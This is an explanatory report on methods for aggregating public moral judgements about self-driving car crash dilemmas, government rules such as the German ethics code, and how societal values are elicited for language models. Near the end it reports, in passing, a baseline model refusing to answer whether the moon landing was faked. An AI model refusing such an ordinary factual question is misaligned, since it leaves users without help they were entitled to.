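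Dong and colleagues then compare the remaining policies in pairs. They count the countries that approve of only one of the two, plus those that approve of neither but prefer one. A policy stays if it beats or ties with every other, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons. This keeps all the policies in a cycle, where each beats the next. It also means that if any policy has every country's approval, all policies without unanimous approval drop out.

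In all 60 runs, at least one policy had the approval of all 137 countries, so the combined rule kept only unanimously approved policies. A version that required only a majority accepted about 27 more policies per run, and the least popular of these was typically approved by 52 per cent of countries. A version that protected minorities without requiring a majority did worse, because in every run it accepted at least one policy that most countries disapproved of.

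The unanimity among 137 countries is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers inferred approval from thresholds they had chosen, and nobody asked people in those countries whether they approved. Most random policies are also far from what any country's visitors preferred, so the few that come close can easily count as approved by every country.

A more serious problem is that each country's weights combine the answers of all its respondents. If 40 per cent of people in every country hated a policy, the weights of all 137 countries might still favour it, and the objection would not show up in any of them. In the same paper, Dong and colleagues used the weights of 301 individuals in a survey about kidneys. No patient had everyone's approval in any of the 60 runs. In 37 runs, a simple majority vote accepted patients whom a minority should have been able to block. The equivalent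 happened in none of the Moral Machine runs. The two exercises differ in other ways too, but this contrast is what one would expect if averaging by country hides minorities.

The rule may also exclude every option. Suppose the three groups in the cycle each approve of their first two choices. Two thirds of the public then approve of each rule, but the group that ranks it last can block it, because 1/2 is more than 1 − 2/3. Society would consent to none of the three, even though a car with failed brakes must still take some path.

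### Who gets a vote?

Noothigattu and colleagues gave each respondent one vote, while Dong and colleagues gave one to each country. A third possibility is to weight the answers so that every adult in the world counts equally. The following invented example has five countries, and within each country all citizens agree.

| Country | Adults | Respondents | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 10,000 | Save children first |
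| B | 30 million | 60,000 | Save the most lives |
| C | 5 million | 5,000 | Never swerve |
| D | 5 million | 5,000 | Never swerve |
| E | 5 million | 5,000 | Never swerve |

The same answers give a clear majority to a different rule under each method of counting. If each country has one vote, "never swerve" wins three of the five votes. If each adult has one vote, "save children first" wins 69 per cent, and if each respondent has one vote, "save the most lives" wins 71 per cent.

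Real countries differ less than this, but their weights differ more. In the published comparison of 130 countries and territories, the largest sample was about 4,400 times the size of the smallest. Counting respondents gives the most influence to places where the website was popular, which is hard to defend as a principle. Counting adults is more democratic but relies heavily on small, self-selected samples from some very populous countries. Counting countries favours people in small ones.

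None of these methods gives extra weight to the people most at risk, such as cyclists. Some of the researchers behind the voting system instead chose voters with a stake in the outcome when they worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. These were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and often answered as many as 100 questions each. It is much harder to list everyone with a stake in how a self-driving car behaves, because the car might hit anyone.

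### Mistakes that everyone shares

Noothigattu and colleagues quote a hope, from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others, that combining many people's views will produce better moral judgements than any individual's, because "idiosyncratic" mistakes will wash out. This is true of mistakes that point in different directions. Suppose the weight that voter i gives to social status is

w_i = w + b + e_i

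where w is the average weight people would give on reflection, b is a bias they share, and e_i is an individual error that averages zero. With 1.3 million voters, the errors almost vanish but the shared bias remains, so the average is w + b.

The Moral Machine is probably an example. Visitors favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the sliders. A system trained only on the dilemmas would learn to favour executives and would do so in every relevant crash. Voting on the learned weights does not help, because every voter's model may contain the same bias.

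Engineers could remove status and gender from the model, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that including them is contentious. But someone would then have to decide which features to remove, and the votes cannot determine that because they don't distinguish preferences people would defend from those they would disown.

### Protecting the worst-off

Derek Leben would prefer that machines not learn morality from human judgements. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he points out that many people in history were raised to approve of slavery and genocide, so a machine trained on their judgements would have learned to approve of them too. He treats morality as the practical problem of getting self-interested individuals to cooperate, which has better and worse solutions whatever people think. His own solution is the algorithm based on John Rawls's ideas that Rahwan mentions, first published in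 *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017).

The car first estimates each person's chance of surviving each action. It then finds the lowest chance under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a car with one passenger that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. The last column follows from the other figures.

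| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on course | 99% | 5% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve into the wall | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1.03 |

The car hits the pedestrians because the lowest chance of survival is then 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if it swerves. This choice leads to nearly three more expected deaths than swerving would. If the two percentages were swapped, the car would swerve.

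Leben has since changed how the rule handles ties between the lowest chances of survival, so it can now distinguish between killing one person and killing five. His earlier method ignored every tied value, so the car would pick at random. In the book, he removes only one tied value from each side and compares again. Hitting the five then still leaves four people facing certain death, while hitting the one leaves nobody, so the car saves the five. But the number of people matters only when there is an exact tie. If the five each had a 1.1 per cent chance of surviving and the lone person had 1 per cent, the car would hit the five, even though no sensor can measure a difference that small.

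The algorithm also gives people an incentive to be more vulnerable. Like the rule in Lin's helmet example, it would often protect the motorcyclist without a helmet. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests this incentive is probably weak, because such crashes are rare and a helmet helps in all the others.

A deeper objection is that a self-interested person behind the veil of ignorance would surely want the car to swerve. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people in the table would have a 79.4 per cent chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 23.8 per cent chance if it braked. The economist John Harsanyi defended this way of reasoning against Rawls. Leben rejects it because it allows benefits to many people to outweigh one person's suffering, but that is a moral reason, and not everyone will share it.

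The algorithm avoids the problem of shared bias because Leben leaves out occupation, race and religion from the start. But a government that adopted it would be choosing one contested theory for everybody. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) count the algorithm among the solutions that rest on a particular moral doctrine. They also draw on Rawls, but on his later work, in which he looks for principles that reasonable citizens with different religions and philosophies can all accept.

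### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models often use human feedback to teach a system preferences that are hard to write down. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this for crashes. People compare two possible actions and say which is more ethical. A Bradley–Terry model learns to give higher scores to the kind of action they prefer, and the driving program is then trained to choose actions that score highly.

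The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision and the car had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They also wrote a codebook that identified the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. After training on human feedback, the program chose that action in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had designed, it chose that action in 90.3 per cent.

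Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the people giving feedback preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to saving the most lives, and that the program learned this preference accurately. They also report signs that the scoring model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental patterns in the feedback. Overfitting seems at least as likely an explanation. The program never swerved left, although this was the right answer in half of the scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice does not by itself explain why a car would swerve right but never left.

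The feedback came from two people, both recruited from a college population. That is too few to separate a widely shared moral view from one rater's quirks. More raters would help, but they would disagree, and a scoring model trained on their pooled answers would combine those answers much as a vote does. The developers would still have to decide whom to recruit and how much each person's answers should count.

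## Should the public's answers decide, and what have governments done?

However researchers combine the public's answers, someone has to decide how much authority to give the result. People who say the answers matter may mean that policymakers should know them, give them some weight, or follow them. Disputes about the Moral Machine are often confused because one side defends a weaker claim than the other side attacks.

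The Moral Machine team thinks the public's answers should inform policy but not dictate it. Awad and colleagues wrote that the public's preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". In two Behavioral Scientist articles, members of the team make a similar case. They argue in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* that nobody should turn the results directly into policy or hand them to engineers as code, and they add in *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass* that a reported preference need not make for wise or just policy. They propose that experts use public opinion to break ties, which gives it some weight, but only when the experts disagree.

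Awad and colleagues go further in one passage of the manuscript of the *Nature* paper, describing machine ethics as an opportunity to decide "as a community" what is right and wrong, and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Some members of the team also helped to build the voting system. Critics understandably thought the team wanted the public's answers to be binding.

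### Preferences and permission

The fiercest of these critics, the philosopher John Harris, attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), and thinks every step fails. In his account, researchers first find out what the public would prefer. Second, they present the result as popular acceptance and use it to reassure buyers and manufacturers. Third, they treat this acceptance as a moral licence. Fourth, they treat it as permission to program cars that kill people outside the car to save those inside.

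His main objection is that what people want does not establish what anyone ought to do. He compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. The team does not claim that public agreement makes a choice morally permissible, so the objection does not undermine its case for informing policymakers. The comparison is also imperfect, because people's preferences do not affect the shape of the earth, but their acceptance of a risk may partly determine whether it is fair to impose it on them.

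Harris does not dismiss public morality altogether. He thinks it develops slowly and often painfully, through history, art, literature and personal experience, and that quick clicks on a website are a poor substitute. His argument is close to Rahwan's reply to Lippmann, and works better against the website than against listening to the public.

He also objects that the team ignores the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to stay alive. Harris infers that a car may not expose innocent road users to death just to spare its occupants. More than a century later, English judges did allow surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. But they decided only after a long legal process, and Harris notes that they confined the ruling to that one case.

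Paulo and colleagues reply that when public preferences conflict with the law, legislatures can change the law, and that such preferences are a normal reason to do so as long as the new law respects constitutional rights. They also point out that the sailors acted in an emergency, while a legislature would make a rule in advance for many future crashes. If the present law forbids a car to choose between two people, both may die when one could have been saved.

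### A choice and a policy

Abby Everett Jaques, also a philosopher, thinks the site asked the wrong question. Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that an algorithm is a policy rather than a person, so we should ask what the world would be like if every car followed the same rule.

Jaques imagines what would happen in a supermarket car park if every car swerved away from children and towards elderly people. Children could dart about safely, but old people would almost certainly be run over. They would lose access to a public place, even though each individual choice to spare a child had seemed reasonable. If cars instead avoided everyone in the road, even by driving onto the pavement, it would make sense for pedestrians to walk in the road. If cars protected only people who crossed legally, the policy would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

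The car park scenario exaggerates the risk to elderly shoppers. Cars move slowly there and can usually brake, and a rule for accident dilemmas would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone. On the rough estimate from Waymo's record, that happens at most about once in 90 million miles, so the rule would hardly change the shoppers' risk. But older people would still have reason to resent it, because a government that adopts such a rule announces that their lives come second.

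The comparison with the death penalty is also inexact. An execution causes an avoidable death, whereas in a dilemma someone will die whatever the car does. We can agree that nobody deserves to die for jaywalking and still think that a person who stepped out against the signal should bear the danger rather than a bystander.

There is still a case for consulting the public, because researchers can ask people about policies too. Bigman and Gray did so, and most of their participants wanted cars to ignore age and gender when given that option. Jaques herself would like to find a game that makes structural questions as much fun as the Moral Machine. Its players could change the street as well as the car, for instance by adding guardrails, moving a crossing or improving the view around it. The Moral Machine doesn't allow such changes because its scenarios begin after the brakes have failed.

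### First reactions and public debate

On the day the results appeared, Lazar and Klein wrote in The Conversation that ethical machines should follow our best judgements, which may not be our first ones. They also showed how little the answers would tell a car that faces uncertainty. Suppose one course has a 10 per cent chance of killing a child and the other a 50 per cent chance of killing a pensioner. If the pensioner's life has a weight of 1 and the child's a weight of w, the car should take the course that endangers the child when

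0.1 × w < 0.5 × 1

that is, when w is less than 5. Someone who would always save the child from certain death might give the child's life a weight of 1.1 or of 50. Their clicks would be the same, but the car would need to behave differently.

Lazar and Klein object more broadly that deciding how to handle moral disagreement is itself a moral problem. Democracies deal with it through participation and debate, in which citizens have to give each other reasons. A human driver could not justify killing someone by pointing out that most people would have made the same choice, and Lazar and Klein think a car's manufacturer cannot either.

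Governments differ somewhat from drivers because they often cite public support as one reason for a law. Awad and colleagues also hoped that their experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations, which is much of what Lazar and Klein want. A survey could help prepare for one by showing where people disagree. For example, a citizens' assembly might need a weekend to discuss age but only an hour to discuss gender.

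Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The Moral Machine team would accept that conclusion if "basis" means something that settles policy. It would be harder to defend the view that the experiment offers policymakers nothing. The preference for saving more lives, for example, also appeared in surveys that did not force people to choose.

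### What it costs to ignore public anger

Policymakers have a practical reason to know the public's views even if those views are wrong. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will inevitably face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

If people gave up self-driving cars in anger over a crash rule, they would have more crashes driving themselves. A regulator might reasonably accept a slightly worse rule to avoid that.

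It is less clear which rule would avoid the anger, since De Freitas and Cikara's results suggest that cars programmed to sacrifice pensioners would also cause plenty. Governments can at least explain their rule before the first such crash, and they will explain it better if they know what people are likely to find offensive.

Public anger cannot be the only test, however. If enough people refused to ride in cars that treated all races equally, the same reasoning would favour cars that discriminate by race. A government that takes public opinion seriously therefore needs some way to decide which opinions to disregard.

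### Filtering the public's answers

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a method for doing this. They agree with Harris that some preferences should have no influence on policy, however many people share them. But they do not think governments can simply leave the matter to moral philosophers, because philosophers disagree. In the ordinary trolley case, utilitarians require the driver to kill one person to save five, some of their opponents forbid it, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and the wording of a case can influence them as it does everyone else. Ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

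The method adapts Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgements instead of one person's. It also has the more limited aim of finding a defensible policy without settling which moral theory is true.

Policymakers first discard answers that depend on the order of the questions, on irrelevant changes in wording or on a passing mood, and they check that the respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population. Where they can, they also compare people's answers with their behaviour. In surveys, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 per cent of those who receive the diagnosis do so. Savulescu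 and colleagues would use such evidence to correct the survey figures. This is sensible for forecasting what people will do, but behaviour is not always the better guide to their values, since people sometimes act against their convictions under pressure.

The policymakers then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. They drop any preference that most reasonable theories reject. A preference that several theories support gains authority, partly because people with different outlooks can accept the resulting policy for their own reasons. Public opinion has the most influence where the theories reasonably disagree.

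Turning all this into policy takes discussion, first among citizens, in juries or assemblies where possible, and then among policymakers and experts, whose proposal still has to go through the ordinary democratic process. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums, using the example of whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their care. They argue that a referendum lets the public decide directly but often gives a coarse answer that hides voters' reasons.

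Two of the Moral Machine's results are easy to judge by this method. Savulescu and colleagues find that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism all reject gender as a reason to spare someone, so the method excludes the preference for sparing women. Utilitarians and contractualists both want to save the greater number, as does almost everyone else. In an earlier study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five people rather than toss a coin between the five and one other person. Kantians may object to trading lives, but there is still a strong case for letting this preference influence policy.

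The result depends on which theories the policymakers consult. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on theories that philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism, while keeping some connection to what the public believes. Choosing the principles most popular with the public instead would help make the policy legitimate. Their approach still requires someone to draw up the list of theories, and where the theories are closely divided, adding one could change the outcome.

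### Should cars spare the young?

The preference for sparing the young is a much harder case. Savulescu and colleagues accepted it at the first stage of screening because the Moral Machine had thousands of visitors from every demographic group, who answered similarly whether they used pictures or written descriptions. This was too lenient, because a large sample does not correct for self-selection, and support for ignoring age depended heavily on the wording of the question. A policymaker who applied the screening strictly would ask for better surveys before moving on to philosophical assessment.

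If the preference for saving younger people did pass, moral theorists would disagree about it. Utilitarians would generally save the younger person, who has more life ahead. Kantians would object to ranking people by age at all. Contractualists would decide from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own age, and their choice would depend partly on the size of the age gap.

Suppose a ten-year-old can expect 70 more years of life, a 20-year-old 60 and an 80-year-old ten. Someone equally likely to be the ten-year-old or the 80-year-old can expect 35 more years if the car always saves the child, but only 20 if the choice is made by coin toss. If the other person is 20 instead of 80, the figures are 35 and 32.5. The coin toss reduces expected life by 15 years in the first case but by only two and a half in the second, and many people might accept that smaller loss for an equal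 chance of being saved.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. When researchers asked which of two infants to save, participants favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a ten-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old.

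According to *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics*, Harris had earlier proposed a different view, the "fair innings argument", which holds that society should use its resources to give everyone a reasonable span of life, originally set at about 70 years. Applied to cars, this would favour a child over an 80-year-old, who has already had a fair innings, but not over a 40-year-old, who has not. Harris also defended a more egalitarian view, on which everyone's wish for the longest and best life they can have deserves equal respect.

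Even people who think age should count disagree about when it should. The Moral Machine's published figure for age does not help them, because it averages over small and large age gaps. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases where some theories support a widespread preference and others reject it, and they leave age for further deliberation. A legislature that wants driverless cars on its roads may have to act before that deliberation is finished.

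### The German code

Germany was the first country to issue official guidelines on such choices. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. No member is listed as holding a post with an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

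The commission met in full five times, heard outside experts and went on test drives. It mentions no public survey in its account of how it worked. It published its 20 rules in June 2017, 16 months before the Moral Machine results appeared. Paulo and colleagues quote Bonnefon, who sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists but regrets that citizens had no chance to express their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

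Most of the rules concern matters other than whom to protect, such as liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Rule 2 allows automated cars to be licensed only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example with defensive driving and better brakes.

| Rule | What the commission decided | How it compares with the Moral Machine |
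|---|---|---|
| 7 | Cars must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Agrees with the preference for humans over pets |
| 9 | Cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | Conflicts with the preferences for the young, women and the fit |
| 9 | General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" | Permits, but does not require, saving the larger group |
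| 9 | People who take part in creating a risk must not sacrifice people who do not | No direct equivalent |

The conflict over age depends partly on which survey is used, since most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study agreed with the commission that cars should ignore age. On gender and fitness, the commission's position was close to what nearly everyone in that study wanted.

The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people could lead to more deaths. In Nyholm and Smids's example of the oncoming truck, the five passengers are taking part in the traffic that created the danger and the pedestrian on the pavement is not, so the car apparently has to stay in its lane, even though four more people will die than if it swerved. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would suit every country, because visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who cross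 illegally. That is a reason to expect the public in those countries to react differently, but it does not show that the rule would be wrong there.

Members of the Moral Machine team found an apparent contradiction in rule 9, which also prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. The prohibition seems to rule out killing one person to save five. One way to reconcile the two parts is to distinguish general settings from decisions about particular people. In the earlier lorry example, moving the car 20 centimetres reduced serious injuries without singling anyone out. But a rule that cars should always hit the smaller group is also a general setting, and it would offset victims in every crash where it applied.

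The commission doubted that anyone could write a fully acceptable program for such cases. Under rule 8, a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and no program can replace the judgement of a responsible driver. Under German law, a driver who killed one person to save several would have acted unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. Courts judge this afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and the commission thought programmers could not readily turn such judgements into instructions. It recommended that an independent public agency collect the lessons from accidents. Rule 12 entitles the public to clear information about how the cars work, but the commission did not provide for asking citizens what the cars should do.

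The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with one member, Christoph Lütge, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". However, a car that ignores personal features still needs an instruction about where to steer.

### From guidelines to law

The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the code, as Traffic Technology Today reported. In March 2021 the federal government introduced a bill on driverless cars in approved areas, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law that summer. It requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

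- The system aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system does not weigh those lives by personal features.

This gave two of the commission's principles legal force. To get an operating permit, a manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that its car meets the conditions. The new wording covers personal features in general, whereas the code named age, gender and constitution.

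The government left out the code's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its protection for uninvolved people. It also did not say whether a car should save the greater number. The aim of reducing harm suggests that it should, but a court might hesitate to treat such a general phrase as permission to sacrifice someone. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues still described the German rules on dilemmas as ambiguous.

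Neither the 20 rules nor these three conditions refer to survey evidence. In 2021, more than two years after the Moral Machine results became public, the government kept the ban on personal features even though most visitors' choices had favoured the young.

The bill also requires whoever keeps the car to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and lets the authority demand this data to check that the car is operating safely. Savulescu and colleagues recommend an ethical audit of what cars actually do, and auditors could use these records.

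The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by a group of independent experts, made recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. These did not bind manufacturers, but in 2022 the Commission set binding technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Like the German law, the requirements prohibit weighing people's lives by personal characteristics. They also prohibit putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. A manufacturer that deliberately programmed its cars to sacrifice pedestrians for its customers would therefore break the rules, even if many buyers preferred such a car.

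Other rule-makers have concentrated on how well cars avoid crashes. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, requires that they cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In Australia, the National Transport Commission left ethical criteria out of a safety consultation because it thought that requiring companies to address them would not make cars safer. Monash University objected that how to bring these cars into the transport system is necessarily an ethical question. Awad and colleagues' example of Programs A and B supports the objection, because the two programs would score the same on a standard based on total deaths.

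## How are society's values sought for language models and other AI systems?

The Moral Machine could describe a crash with nine factors because the researchers decided what a crash could contain. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has to respond to whatever people type. One user may ask whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, released both questions in *CoVal*, a collection of 986 prompts with people's views on how a chatbot should answer them. Those people had to weigh neutrality against guidance, or caution against helpfulness. No list of nine factors covers such cases, and a chatbot can answer each in many different ways.

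Some researchers have put the old accident dilemmas to language models because people's answers to them already exist. AI companies have asked the public for rules or for opinions on particular answers.

### Language models take the Moral Machine

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested 75 versions of language models on text descriptions of accident dilemmas. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000 because they are slower. Takemoto then calculated the same nine AMCEs for each model that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, and measured how far each model's AMCEs were from those of the Moral Machine's visitors. He used the formula with which Awad and colleagues had compared countries, but did not standardise the AMCEs.

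Larger models' judgements were closer to the visitors'. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. A model ten times as large was typically about 21 per cent closer, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, and Takemoto relied on estimates of size for models whose developers keep it secret. Reasoning at length also reduced the distance, mainly in small models. His fitted equation implies a reduction of about 30 per cent at one billion parameters but only 9 per cent at 100 billion.

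A model that tossed a coin for every dilemma would have nine effects of zero, a distance of about 1.07 from the visitors' published preferences. One of Takemoto's equations gives a typical distance of 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion, so small models were typically further from the visitors' preferences than a coin-tossing model would be.

The models may still have favored the same groups as the visitors did. A model that always saved the younger group would agree with the majority on age every time, but its effect for age would be 1, compared with the visitors' 0.49. That is further from the visitors' effect than the coin's, which is 0.

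Takemoto thinks the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because he generated the dilemmas from a vast number of combinations. However, a model could have learned the results without being trained on those particular dilemmas. Journalists and academics have written since 2018 that people prefer to spare the young, and a larger model may have memorised more of what they wrote.

### Is the average a sensible target?

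A model that copied the visitors' preferences exactly, except that it ignored social status, fitness and gender, would have a distance of √(0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or 0.40. It could reduce that distance by learning to favour executives over homeless people, even though most people said they wanted cars to ignore all three features when researchers gave them that option.

People's answers can also be a poor guide when their own interests are at stake. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o model on economic games. One was trained to pursue its own interest, and the other to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions answered that a self-driving car should save the greater number. But the self-interested version gave answers less favorable to buying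 such a car when family members would be on board, much like the participants in the 2015 surveys, while the other version's answers stayed the same. A developer who wanted the more human answers on this question would therefore have to choose the self-interested version.

A global average also hides differences between countries, and Takemoto warns that his results might change if he compared the models with particular cultures. Ng and Kasneci made such a comparison in June 2026. They imagined robots that use a language model to decide whom to help first. In a hotel evacuation, for example, a robot can go to three wheelchair users or to one. In a clinic, it can give a rehabilitation session to a chief executive or to a homeless patient. Four models answered nine such questions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, with the United States, China, Japan and Mexico as the settings. With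 four prompt styles and 100 repetitions, this gave 57,600 decisions.

The researchers tested whether the models' answers put the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine had. They compared the countries in pairs and calculated

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Moral Machine visitors from the United States had the strongest preference for saving more people, followed by those from Mexico, China and Japan. If a model chose the larger group 100 per cent of the time for the United States, 98 for Mexico, 90 for China and 95 for Japan, it would put five of the six pairs of countries in the right order and reverse only China and Japan, so τ would be (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A model that gave the same answers for every country would score 0.

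The overall τ was 0.086, so the models' answers hardly reflected the differences between countries. Naming the country in the prompt made no difference on average. Giving examples of what people there tend to prefer raised τ to 0.319, but such examples nearly tell the models the answer. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

It is not obvious that a robot should match the rate at which each country's visitors saved the larger group. Visitors from all four countries favoured the larger group and differed only in how strongly. Japanese visitors saved it in about 69 per cent of decisions, but that doesn't mean Japanese hotel guests want a robot to abandon the larger group in three evacuations out of ten. A robot that always helped the larger group would fail the test, although it might suit most people in every country.

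Ng and Kasneci use each country's preferences to expose differences that someone should examine. They don't recommend copying those preferences, and they leave the choice of policy to the organisations that use the robots, in consultation with the communities affected and within the limits of people's rights. Their most worrying result, which doesn't depend on the Moral Machine, is the difference between models. In the English questions about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90 per cent, so a homeless patient's place in the queue could depend on which model the clinic bought.

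### Models in place of respondents

A company might be tempted to skip the survey and ask a model what people would say. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on this, using 20 sets of human answers that included the Moral Machine's. Each model had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score is roughly

score = 100 × (1 − error of the prediction / error of an even split)

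A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0. If 80 per cent of people choose A and 20 per cent choose B, an even split is wrong by 30 points. A model that predicts 70 and 30 is wrong by 10 points, a third of that error, so it scores 67.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on average, and ten models scored below zero. The models predicted answers to ordinary opinion surveys better than choices in moral dilemmas. They also did worse at predicting the answers of a particular group, especially one defined by how religious its members were.

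The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, but made them worse where opinion was most divided. Hu and colleagues explain that this training rewards a model for finding the single best response, so it learns to neglect the others. The worse predictions are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to replace surveys with models, since surveys are needed mainly where people disagree.

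These models are also from 2025 or earlier, and today's probably predict better, because scores rose with model size and general knowledge. But better predictions would not remove Hu and colleagues' other objection, that replacing participants with models could deprive marginalised communities of the chance to shape decisions that affect them. Under Rahwan's social contract, too, a company would still have to ask people even if it correctly predicted that they would agree to a rule.

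### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked members of the public to write a list of principles for a language model. It already trained its models with such a list, called a "constitution", which its own staff had put together from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". During training, the model produces pairs of responses to a prompt and learns to prefer whichever fits a principle better. Anthropic worked on the public's list with the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in how AI develops.

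Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting 30 times, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

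Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because adding a principle could not give a chatbot the means to do so. Some models can now send messages and use websites, so a company repeating the exercise would have to let people vote on that statement.

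To protect minorities, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose the first group contains 80 per cent of the participants. If 95 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second agree with a statement, overall support is 82 per cent but the score is 0.29. If 80 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second agree with another statement, overall support is also 82 per cent, but the score is 0.74. Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so they would have kept only the second statement. They chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

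The score depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement supported by 90 per cent of each group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, which would be too low for it to be included.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and making answers accessible to people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did as well as the other model in mathematics and language. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

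These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. The sample was also small and entirely American.

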